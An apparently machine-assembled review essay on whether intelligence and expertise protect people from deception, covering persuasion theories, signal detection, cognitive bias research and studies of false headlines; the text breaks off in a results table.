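# Whether intelligence and expertise protect people from deception and manipulation

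## What it means to be deceived, and what intelligence and expertise measure

Psychologists, criminologists and security researchers have studied for decades whether intelligence, education and expertise protect people from deception and manipulation. Their research covers false news, fraudulent emails, investment scams, cults and faked scientific papers, and it has not produced a simple answer.

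Different kinds of deception can catch different kinds of people. Christine Kieffer and Gary Mottola, who reviewed American fraud research for Mitchell, Hammond and Utkus's *Financial Decision Making and Retirement Security in an Aging World* (2017), found that victims of investment fraud tended to be college-educated, financially literate men, while victims of lottery fraud were more often older single women with less education and lower incomes. Someone who studied only one of these scams would draw the wrong general rule. This variation is a problem for two common views about intelligence and deception. One is that clever people are safe because deception relies on mistakes in reasoning, and they make fewer of them. The other is that clever people are easier to fool because they trust their own judgement too much and are good at arguing themselves into things.

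Part of the trouble is that "clever" and "fooled" each cover several different things.

### Deception, manipulation and honest persuasion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A friend who passes on a false rumour in good faith has therefore not deceived anyone. A liar whom nobody believes hasn't either, because deceiving, unlike lying, requires that someone come to hold the false belief.

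People can also deceive without saying anything false. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, he is deceived by a true statement, and checking it would not have helped. People can also deceive without words, for instance by packing a bag to make a thief think they are leaving.

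Definitions of deception differ on whether the deceiver must believe the claim is false. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it isn't. On the traditional definition, he has not deceived her, because he did not believe the bridge was dangerous. The philosopher Thomas Carson's looser definition requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true, so under it Michael has deceived her. Carson's definition seems more useful here, since a good deal of sales talk and false news comes from people who don't care whether their claims are true.

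Researchers rarely measure deception exactly as philosophers define it. A psychologist who asks people to rate false headlines records false beliefs, whether or not the headline's writer meant to deceive anyone. A company that sends its staff simulated phishing (messages that pose as legitimate to get a click, a password or a payment) records clicks, and a person can click without forming much of a belief about the message.

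Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the example of Irving, who has failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants. He might exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or lead her to doubt her own judgement. Most philosophers distinguish such tactics from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what the tactics have in common. Some say manipulation bypasses the target's reason, but a target can easily notice nagging or a guilt trip and still think freely. Others treat it as trickery, which fits gaslighting well but peer pressure poorly. A third group describes it as pressure short of coercion, though most of them say this covers only some manipulation. A rough definition is enough for reading the evidence: manipulation is steering someone's choices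 by means that bypass or exploit their judgement, with or without a false statement.

The disagreement matters in practice because reasoning ability clearly helps people resist trickery, but it is much less clear how it helps them resist pressure. Someone who sees through a trick is usually no longer fooled by it, while the target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what the other person is after and gives in anyway.

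Honest persuasion means giving people reasons that the persuader thinks are good and letting them weigh those reasons. Any test of gullibility should include it, because someone who resists manipulation by never changing their mind is also very hard to inform.

### Intelligence, reflection, education and expertise

In Linda Gottfredson's widely used definition, intelligence involves the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn quickly, and is more than book learning (quoted in *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*). Psychologists measure it with batteries of varied tasks, such as completing number series, rotating shapes in the mind and spotting the rule in a grid of patterns. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman explained this by a general factor, *g*, which IQ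 scores estimate. Many psychologists also separate fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) from crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge).

Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check a tempting first answer. Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), published in 2005, measures it with questions that have an obvious but wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Most people quickly answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) gave 4,407 people a variant in which a drill and a hammer cost $330 together and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Two-thirds said that the hammer cost $30, and only 26% gave the correct answer of $15.

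Researchers disagree about whether this test measures anything beyond ability, and Meyer's team included people from both sides. Two members, Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, had argued that the CRT is just a maths test. The team compared it with eight ordinary maths questions that had no trap, and scores on the two correlated at 0.75 (on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The maths questions better predicted arithmetic skill, but the CRT better predicted everything else the team tried, including belief in the paranormal, choices about risk and delay, and performance on trick questions without any maths. The team then told people which answers they had got wrong and let them try again. Average scores rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, and the corrected scores behaved more like maths scores, as one would expect if the CRT also measures whether people notice the trap.

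However, Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, pooled earlier studies and found no sign of a separate reflection factor. Intelligence and numerical ability accounted for 69% of the variation in reflection scores. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, analysed data from 249 people. CRT scores correlated at 0.62 with a 16-item intelligence test, but had no detectable relation to the time people spent on the questions or to personality scales for diligence, perfectionism and prudence. This casts doubt on the idea that high scorers are simply the people who stop and think. The collaboration's retry experiment still makes it likely that the CRT measures something beyond intelligence, but the overlap is large. If a study finds that "reflective"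 people are harder to fool but did not measure intelligence, it may have found an effect of intelligence.

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys thinking. Questionnaires measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". It is only weakly related to intelligence. Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, combined the available studies of this trait and a near-identical one and found a correlation of 0.23 with general intelligence, so enjoyment of thinking and intelligence share about 5% of their variation. Many people enjoy hard thinking without being especially good at it, or are good at it without especially enjoying it.

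Surveys of fraud victims seldom include an intelligence test, so researchers often use years of schooling or highest qualification as a rough substitute. Brighter children stay in school longer, and schooling also raises test scores. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* cites estimates of 5.23 IQ points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education, and questions whether even the last gain is real. Education also brings things that IQ tests don't measure, such as a larger income and a professional network, and these may attract swindlers.

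Domain expertise is skill and knowledge in one field, gained through training and practice. In everyday speech, an expert is someone with qualifications and a reputation. *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks* contrasts this with the stricter sense researchers use, which requires reproducible performance on tasks typical of the field. Chess is a convenient case because ratings measure skill directly. In *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues found that skill correlated at about 0.24 with fluid reasoning. The link with cognitive ability was weaker among ranked players (0.14) than among unranked ones (0.32). A strong player's rating therefore reveals little about how intelligent that player is compared with other strong players.

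In *Jack of all trades, master of one*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2024) tested how far expertise carries over by comparing 93 novices with 85 forensic examiners, who compare faces, fingerprints or fired cartridge cases for a living. Each person judged whether pairs of items from all three fields, and pairs of unfamiliar objects, came from the same source. Examiners did best in their own field. They also beat novices outside it, but by a smaller margin. However, all of these tasks involved careful visual comparison. Spotting a liar may have little in common with a physicist's or surgeon's work, so we can't assume that their skill carries over.

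### Discrimination ability and response bias

Suppose two readers look at a mixture of true and false news items and flag the ones they think are false. Both flag 80% of the false items, but Reader A also wrongly flags 20% of the true ones, and Reader B wrongly flags 60%. A study that used only false items would give them the same score. With equal numbers of true and false items, A is right 80% of the time and B 60%.

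Signal detection theory separates the two things that such scores mix together. Discrimination ability is how well a person tells true items from false ones. Response bias is a general leaning to call items true, or to call them false. The theory supposes that each item gives the reader some impression of fakeness, stronger on average for the false items, and that the reader flags whatever passes a personal threshold. The usual measure of discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds of item:

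d′ = z(share of false items flagged) − z(share of true items flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The difference is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68, for A and 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59, for B. A's threshold is midway between the two kinds of item, while B's is so low that most items exceed it.

People can become more suspicious without getting better at discriminating between true and false items. If a frightening lecture led A to flag 93% of false items and 42% of true ones, A would catch more fakes than before, but d′ would still be 1.68. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, cite a similar effect in work by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, where people spotted more misinformation after a training exercise only because they had become readier to call any news false.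 Sultan and colleagues separated suspicion from discrimination in a large pooled analysis of headline studies, and argue that much earlier research confuses the two.

Indiscriminate suspicion does more harm when fakes are rare. In an inbox of 1,000 emails with 10 fakes, A and B would each catch 8 of the fakes. But A would also reject 198 of the 990 honest messages, and B would reject 594, too many for either to keep doing a job that depends on email.

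### Why victim counts can mislead

Outside the laboratory, a person must pass through several stages to become a victim. A swindler has to reach them, they have to engage (open the message, take the call), and they have to comply by handing over money or information. The chance of becoming a victim is the product:

chance of being targeted × chance of engaging once targeted × chance of complying once engaged

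Suppose swindlers reach half the members of a wealthy, well-educated group, a fifth of those reached engage, and a tenth of those who engage comply. Then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.0%, of the group become victims. In a second group, swindlers reach only a tenth of the members, a fifth of those reached engage, and three-tenths of those who engage comply, so 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6%, become victims. The wealthy group has a larger share of victims, but its susceptibility, the chance of being deceived once an attempt has arrived, is only 2%, compared with 6% in the second group.

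Repeated attempts add to the distortion. If each attempt carries an independent risk, ten attempts at 2% give a person an 18% chance of falling for at least one, while two attempts at 6% give a 12% chance. Differences in exposure, meaning how often a person meets an attempt, can therefore outweigh a real difference in susceptibility. Exposure does vary with education in Kieffer and Mottola's data, where college-educated Americans reported about a third more types of fraudulent investment offer than others did.

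A list of famous clever victims is worse evidence than a survey because it leaves out the clever people who rejected the same pitch, so it can't show how often clever people are deceived. It also leaves out most of the ordinary victims, whose losses never made the news. If swindlers approached 10,000 highly intelligent people and 10,000 others, and 1% of the first group and 5% of the second fell for it, there would be 100 clever victims and 500 others. If journalists then wrote about one in five of the clever victims, because a duped professor is a good story, and one in a hundred of the rest, the public would read about 20 clever victims and 5 others. Clever people would make up four-fifths of the published cases despite being one-fifth as likely to be deceived. Embarrassment distorts the list further, since many victims never report a fraud.

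Such a list can still refute the claim that intelligence makes people immune to deception, since one counterexample is enough. A well-documented case may also show how a particular deception got past a particular expert, but neither the case nor the list can show how often such people are deceived.

### Kinds of evidence

Research designs range from tightly controlled to anecdotal. In controlled studies, psychologists compare people's test scores with their performance on reasoning problems and on true and false headlines, or randomly assign people to different persuasive messages. Everyone faces the same material, so exposure is equal, but little is at stake and participants know they are in a study. Engineers can repeat the same attack on an AI model many times, with more control than any human study allows. Simulated phishing and fake papers sent to reviewers test people during their ordinary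 work. These studies control the targeting and record real behaviour, but they often lack a measure of intelligence and sometimes include no honest items for comparison. Blind tests, in which experts try to tell machine-made work from human work, include both kinds, so researchers can properly estimate how well experts tell the two apart.

Surveys of fraud victims cover real losses, but they don't separate how often people are targeted from how easily they are deceived, and they depend on what people remember and will admit. Membership records of cults and extremist movements show who joined, but rarely who was approached and declined. Case histories of defrauded investors and of scientists taken in by mediums are the most detailed, but they are chosen because the victim was clever and the deception worked.

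## Theories of why ability might protect people, and why it might not

Ability might protect people because false stories tend to contain mistakes, which able people are better at finding. But psychologists have described several ways ability might make no difference, or even help the deceiver. Most of their theories concern persuasion or reasoning in general, so deriving a prediction about deception from them usually takes an extra step.

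### Understanding a message and yielding to it

The social psychologist William McGuire proposed a two-step model of persuasion in *Personality and susceptibility to social influence* (1968). A message changes people's opinions only if they take it in and then accept it. McGuire called these steps reception and yielding, and the chance of an opinion change is their product:

chance of opinion change = chance of understanding the message × chance of yielding to it once understood

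Intelligence should raise the chance of understanding and lower the chance of yielding, because able people follow more of what they hear but also think of more objections to it. Some invented numbers show what can happen:

| Message | Low ability | Middle ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly complicated | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Very simple | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 |
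| Complicated and hard to fault | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |

With the fairly complicated message, people of middling ability are twice as likely to change their minds as anyone else, because the least able mostly miss the point and the most able mostly understand it but reject it. With a very simple message, nearly everyone understands, so only how readily they yield matters, and the most able are the least likely to be persuaded. If the message is complicated and even clever people struggle to find the flaw, the most able are the easiest to persuade.

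This can be written as a formula. Suppose ability *a* runs from 0 to 1, the chance of understanding is *a*, and the chance of yielding is 1 − *ka*, where *k* is how strongly ability builds resistance. The chance of persuasion is then *a*(1 − *ka*), which is highest at *a* = 1/(2*k*). If *k* is 1, the peak is in the middle of the scale. If *k* is 0.5 or less, the chance of persuasion rises all the way to the top.

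McGuire expected the peak to move with the situation in this way. This flexibility makes the model realistic but hard to refute, since a researcher can choose probabilities to fit almost any pattern in the data. A fair test has to measure understanding separately, or vary the message's difficulty and check that the peak moves as expected. Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood later pooled experiments to test the model.

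The model implies that ability should help most against crude scams. Anyone can understand an email about an undelivered parcel, but many people wouldn't understand an options-trading scheme well enough to fall for it. This might partly explain why Kieffer and Mottola found educated victims in investment fraud and less educated ones in lottery fraud, although swindlers choosing different targets would produce the same pattern.

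### Arguments and cues

People often accept a conclusion because a doctor or a famous economist endorsed it, without following the argument. McGuire's multiplication does not obviously account for this. Chaiken (1980) pointed out that much persuasion research had assumed that speakers, messages and audiences affect persuasion only through reception and yielding. She distinguished systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule such as "experts are usually right".

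Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model relies on a similar distinction. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the content of a message, which people do to varying degrees. At the high end, the central route, people change their minds by carefully considering the information they take to be central to the question, as Petty, Cacioppo and David Schumann put it in *Central and Peripheral Routes*. At the low end, the peripheral route, people go by cues such as the speaker's status or good looks. Which route someone takes depends on whether they want to think about the message and are able to.

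Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, is the personality trait most closely tied to this model. Briñol and Petty's *Individual Differences in Attitude Change* reports that people high in it consistently examine messages more closely and rely on the quality of the information, while people low in it rely more on simple cues. A swindler who depends mainly on a uniform or a celebrity endorsement should therefore have less success with people high in need for cognition.

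Ability may not protect people from a swindler with good false arguments. If a fabricated medical trial reports a large sample, random assignment and a clear benefit, a reader who understands trials will find it more convincing than one who doesn't. Thinking about the design won't reveal that nobody recruited any patients. The careful reader may also be harder to correct afterwards. Briñol and Petty expect attitudes that people form through effortful thinking to be strong, because people have supporting reasons ready.

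Careful thinkers can also lose their advantage under pressure. According to Briñol and Petty, someone who wants the truth but can't examine a message properly, perhaps because of noise or distraction, will look for signs of credibility instead. A false deadline could presumably have the same effect. Briñol and Petty add that wanting the truth doesn't guarantee objectivity.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) doubted that there are two routes to persuasion. They argued that a speaker's credentials are evidence, just as an argument is, and that judging their worth can take as much thought. This seems right to me for fraud, where checking whether an auditor exists may be more useful than analysing the accounts.

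### Noticing that there is something to think about

Someone who is excellent at reasoning can still fail to reason when it matters. This idea is central to the psychologist Keith Stanovich's account of rational thinking, much of which he developed with Richard West. People taking an intelligence test know that they are facing problems and should do their best, but a swindler gives no such warning and tries to make the transaction look routine.

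Stanovich separates the capacity for reasoning, which IQ tests measure well, from the disposition to use it. He also stresses "mindware", the rules, facts and strategies a person has learned, such as basic probability or how a pyramid scheme works. People avoid a tempting mistake only if they have the relevant mindware, notice that their first response may be wrong, and have enough capacity to suppress it and work out a better one. Intelligence helps mainly with the last of these.

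Stanovich did not reduce this to a formula, but multiplying the three chances illustrates it. Suppose two people each have a 90% chance of knowing the relevant facts and a 20% chance of noticing that anything is wrong. Once they notice, the more intelligent person has a 95% chance of working out the answer, and the other has a 60% chance. The more intelligent person then has a 17% chance of avoiding the mistake, compared with 11% for the other. If a warning raises the chance of noticing to 80%, those figures become 68% and 43%, and the gap grows from 6 percentage points to 25. On this account, intelligence should matter much more when something prompts people to think.

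In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled decisions by firefighters and others, give two examples of people failing to use what they knew. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got the bat-and-ball question wrong, although they could surely do the arithmetic. Ability did seem to help, since up to 90% got it wrong at somewhat less selective universities. In 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample they would use in various situations. Going by intuition, the experts chose badly and failed to apply rules they certainly knew.

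### Reasoning towards a preferred conclusion

Motivated reasoning is a different kind of failure, because the person may be thinking hard. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people can believe what they want to only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable to them. If she is right, people who are skilled at reasoning can believe more of what they want to, because they can find such justifications for more things.

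Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, applied this idea to political disputes over scientific facts. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but a person who disagrees with their group about it can lose friends and standing. Kahan concluded that people have good personal reasons to fit the evidence to their group's position, and that the most skilled reasoners do it best. His theory implies that political groups should disagree more as numeracy or cognitive reflection rises. If poor reasoning were the only cause of their disagreement, they should disagree less. Kahan and his critics have tested this with politically charged data.

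On this theory, clever people would help to deceive themselves when a deceiver tells them what they want to hear, because they can explain away the warning signs. The same people would be very hard to fool with an unwelcome story. In signal detection theory, this means a reader's threshold for calling an item false would be higher for welcome items than for unwelcome ones, and the difference would be larger for skilled readers.

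Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) cite the political scientist John Zaller's argument that people reject messages that clash with their leanings only if they know enough to see the clash. A voter who doesn't know which party supports a tax can't reject an argument for it on party grounds. Better-informed voters can, so they are more likely to reject the other side's propaganda, but also its honest arguments.

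However, defending an existing belief isn't always a sign of bias. Briñol and Petty note that people may defend an attitude because they believe it is accurate. The better someone's reasons for a belief, the more suspicious they should be of a claim that contradicts it. Widening disagreement among skilled people could therefore come from what they already knew rather than from bias. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to measure people's earlier beliefs as well as their loyalties.

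### Trust by default, or constant vigilance

The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks people usually don't consider whether someone is lying. According to his truth-default theory, published in 2014, they believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, shifty behaviour, a warning from a third party, or a story that contradicts itself or known facts. Even then, they conclude that someone is lying only if the evidence is strong enough.

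Levine considers this sensible because most communication is honest. If 98 out of 100 statements are true, someone who believes all of them is right 98% of the time, while a doubter would reject many honest statements. But a liar who avoids the triggers will usually succeed. Intelligence should do little to prevent this, though specific knowledge might, because an accountant can see that a story conflicts with the facts when other people notice nothing odd. In a book excerpt published by the University of Illinois, the psychologist Daniel Simons warns that "defaulting to belief puts us more at risk than ever".

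In a 2010 paper on what they call epistemic vigilance, Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and five colleagues argued that people must have ways of protecting themselves from deception. If speakers had routinely exploited listeners, listeners would have stopped paying attention, and communication could not have lasted in human evolution. On this account, people check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. They do this in the background, much as pedestrians in a crowd keep track of everyone around them without being afraid.

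Levine accepts that people react to warning signs, and Sperber and his colleagues accept that people believe most of what they hear. The two sides disagree about whether any checking happens before suspicion arises. One way to test this is to distract people. If belief is the default and doubt takes effort, distracted people should accept more implausible claims. Mercier has since argued the reverse, that people who can't evaluate a message reject it and keep their existing beliefs.

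Vigilance has limits even if Mercier is right. Checking claims against existing beliefs won't catch falsehoods that agree with those beliefs, and *The Psychology of Falsehood* (Nandi, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2025) suggests that repetition can also make people more likely to judge news true. Suspicion isn't always enough either. The University of Illinois article compares scams to a magic show, where the audience knows the magician will deceive them but still can't work out the tricks because the magician controls what they see.

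### When experts can trust their intuition

Experts often judge by recognition. A chess master knows an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and sees a good move without calculating every alternative. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care have noticed dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree about when such intuitions deserve trust, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

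Fighting fires and caring for sick infants meet the conditions fairly well. Picking individual stocks does not, because any public information that reliably predicted a price would already have changed it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician whose predictions about which patients would develop typhoid came true because he was infecting them himself, by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

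A competent deceiver can undermine both conditions. An art forger studies the signs that experts use to recognise genuine paintings and reproduces them, so the signs stop being reliable. If the forgery succeeds, the expert gets no feedback, or learns only that the sale went well, and can mistake years of undetected errors for success. Confidence doesn't help the expert tell good judgments from bad ones, since Kahneman and Klein found that correct and faulty intuitions feel the same.

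They also hold that expertise is usually uneven, even within one profession. Auditors who are skilled with hard data such as unpaid invoices may be much less skilled with signs of fraud. This example rests only on a personal communication from the psychologist James Shanteau, but it is the closest they come to discussing deception by swindlers.

Kahneman and Klein also class poker and warfare as environments with valid cues, even though opponents in both try hard to mislead each other. Poker players see thousands of hands and often find out soon afterwards whether an opponent was bluffing. So deception doesn't always prevent people from learning to detect it. Learning is harder when attempts at deception are rare or the truth emerges late, which is probably the usual situation for a scientist reviewing a faked paper or an investor in a fraudulent fund.

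### The predictions side by side

Some of these theories could be true together. Stanovich and Levine, for instance, both expect ability to matter more once something has made people suspicious. But each theory makes a prediction that would count against it if it turned out to be wrong.

| Theory | Prediction about deception | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire's two-step model | The least able are most easily persuaded by simple messages, and people of middling or high ability by complicated ones | Ability has the same effect however difficult the message is |
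| Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model | People who think hard resist false cues such as status, but not strong false arguments | Hard thinkers resist strong false arguments as well as they resist cues |
| Stanovich's account of rational thinking | Intelligence protects people mainly when they have the relevant knowledge and notice a need to think | Intelligence protects people equally without a prompt or relevant knowledge |
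| Kahan's motivated reasoning | Skilled people favour welcome claims over unwelcome ones more strongly than others do | Skill improves judgement of welcome and unwelcome claims alike |
| Levine's truth-default theory | Ability makes little difference until something triggers suspicion | People regularly doubt lies when no trigger is present |
| Sperber and Mercier's epistemic vigilance | Most people reject implausible claims without a warning, even when distracted | Distraction makes people accept more implausible claims |
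| Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise | Experts detect deceptions they have often met and soon learned the truth about, but have little advantage with others | Experts detect rare deceptions just as well without such feedback |

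## Test scores compared with reasoning errors and belief in false news

People who score higher on ability tests are, on average, better at avoiding reasoning errors and telling true news from false. The advantage is clear for some errors and close to zero for others, and psychologists disagree about why.

### Errors that ability prevents and errors it doesn't

In psychology, a bias is an error that many people make in the same direction. Stanovich and West found in seven studies that many biases had no correlation with cognitive ability, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Keith Stanovich and what IQ is good for* (2009). More able people were as likely as others to let an irrelevant number sway their estimates (anchoring), to persist with something because they had already paid for it (the sunk-cost effect), and to judge evidence by whether it suited their own side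 (myside bias).

In another experiment, however, Stanovich and West found biases that more able people did tend to avoid. One was belief bias, which means accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. Another was denominator neglect, as when someone prefers 9 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because nine is more than one. A third appears in Peter Wason's four-card problem. The cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People have to say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule. Most choose A alone or A and 4. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, and nothing behind the 4 could. Only five of Wason's first 128 students got it right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021).

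In an experiment on myside bias, Stanovich and West told some American students that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. They told other students the same thing about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and 51% thought Germany should ban it. The statistic was a real one about the Explorer. Students in the top half for ability favoured their own country's car as much as students in the bottom half.

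These results fit Stanovich's view that intelligence helps mainly when people notice a need to think. In tests of belief bias, the instructions tell people to assume that the premises are true and to ignore what they know. Nobody told the students in the car experiment to set their loyalties aside, and each student saw only one version, with nothing to compare it to. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich reports that several classic biases, including anchoring, are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version. Ordinary life usually resembles this design, since an investor sees one sales pitch and not a neutral rewrite of it.

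Swindlers could exploit some of the biases that cognitive ability doesn't reduce. The sunk-cost effect could keep a victim paying "release fees" for money that doesn't exist, and anchoring could make a price seem low next to an invented original price.

### The bias blind spot

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. In 2012 West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described several biases to students and asked how prone they were to each one and how prone the average student at their university was. Students with higher ability scores tended to report a slightly bigger difference between themselves and the average student. Jonah Lehrer's New Yorker article on the study was titled "Why smart people are stupid", and many readers concluded that clever people are more biased.

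*The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that West's team had twice written that most biases are less common among abler people. The exception was the blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others, which was more common among abler people. Its correlations with four measures of ability and thinking style ran from about 0.10 to 0.26. An able person who claims to be less biased than average may also be right. One contributor to the discussion added that abler students had done better on three of the nine questions that tested for bias, and no measurably worse on the others.

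Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, checked that last possibility. They ran two experiments with Canadian and American adults, 653 in the first and 404 in the second, and gave everyone a short ability test instead of asking them to remember their university entrance scores. The size of the blind spot correlated with ability at 0.20 in both. In the second experiment they also tested people for six of the biases. More able people were less prone to three of them, but this did not explain their larger blind spots, so their higher opinion of themselves was not simply accurate.

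However, the correlation had a different source in each experiment. In the first, more able people rated themselves as less biased, and in the second they rated other people as more biased. Mandel's team suspects that much of the blind spot comes from the wording of the questionnaire, which tells participants that psychologists have found a bias in people generally and then asks how biased the average respondent is. Participants may just be repeating what they have read. In the first experiment, 74% rated other people above the midpoint of the scale, but only 50% rated themselves above it. In an earlier study by other researchers, people mostly rated their own parents as no more biased than themselves, which suggests that they reserve high ratings for strangers they know only from the description.

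The bias blind spot may matter for deception even if it has little to do with intelligence. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, built a 14-item scale to measure it and concluded that it was distinct from intelligence and decision-making ability. People who scored high on the scale gave less weight to others' advice and gained less from training to reduce a different bias. They would presumably also be slow to listen to a relative who warns that an investment looks like a scam.

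### Is rationality separate from intelligence?

Stanovich concludes from the missing correlations that IQ tests leave out much of what makes people rational. But poor measurement could also produce low correlations. Researchers have often tested each bias with a single question, and a single answer depends heavily on luck, mood and whether the person has seen the puzzle before. The standard formula for the effect of such noise is:

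observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and avoiding some bias is 0.5, the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9, and a single bias question has a reliability of 0.2. The observed correlation would then be about 0.21. Ten such questions together would have a reliability of about 0.71, which would raise the observed correlation to 0.40.

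Samples of university students make this worse, because students differ less in ability than the public does. So do experiments like the one about cars, in which each person sees only one version and so gets no individual bias score. Researchers can then only check whether the gap between the two groups changes with ability, which takes many participants to detect. Low correlations in these studies are therefore weaker evidence than they look, although noise alone would not explain why ability predicts some biases and not others.

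Giving people several tests of each ability and analysing only what the tests have in common removes most of the noise. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, did this with 331 people, using the four-card problem and three tests of reasoning about probability. Rationality and general intelligence correlated at 0.54, which is much higher than the single-question studies suggest, but the two still share only about 29% of their variation. Only some of the rationality tests drew on a common ability.

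Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh went further and argued that rationality hardly differs from intelligence. He analysed data from 1,570 twins who had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, which he called "a great little IQ test", along with tests of vocabulary, number and pattern-finding. Dolan (2025) reports in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* that a single general ability accounted for all the scores, and that adding a separate rationality factor did not improve the model's fit. Much of the overlap between the scores was genetic.

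This is good evidence about the CRT, which other researchers had already found to overlap heavily with intelligence, but not about myside bias, which Bates didn't measure. Results are less clear when researchers use a wider range of tasks. Grimm and Richter (2024) gave 299 people four kinds of reasoning test and found a general factor as well as separate factors for particular kinds of error. Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, found only a weak general factor. Numeracy and actively open-minded thinking (the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view) explained most of it.

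The two sides are partly arguing about different errors. Intelligence helps people solve puzzles that have a demonstrable right answer, but it seems to help much less with judging unwelcome claims fairly. People need both skills to evaluate political news.

### Reflection and false headlines

In most experiments on false news, researchers take false headlines from fact-checking sites and true ones from mainstream outlets, lay them out like Facebook posts, and ask people how accurate each one is. *Lazy, not biased* (2019), by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, did this with 3,446 online participants, who also took the CRT. High scorers were better at telling true headlines from false ones. They were also less likely to believe false headlines that favoured their own party. If people used their reasoning skill to defend their side, high scorers should have been more likely to believe these headlines.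 Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for false news because they don't think enough.

The finding that high scorers are better at judging headlines has held up better than the explanation that other people are lazy. Glöckner and Jekel found that high scorers also made more rational choices in problems with no tempting wrong answer to resist. The high scorers seemed to weigh information the same way as everyone else, but more efficiently and consistently. Their advantage with headlines may therefore come from greater competence rather than greater effort.

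The largest body of evidence is Sultan and colleagues' pooled analysis of the original data from 31 American experiments, which covers 256,337 judgements of headlines by 11,561 people. On average, people were right 68% of the time, and they were about equally accurate on true and false headlines. A positive figure in the last column of the table means a greater tendency to call headlines true, whether or not they are.

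| Factor | Effect on discrimination | Effect on leaning to say "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Higher CRT score | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older age | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | 0.07 (not clearly different from zero) | 0.10 |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 | 0.12 |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | 0.10 (not clearly different from zero) | 0.29 |
| Reader finds the headline familiar | 0.16 (not clearly different from zero) | 1.03 |

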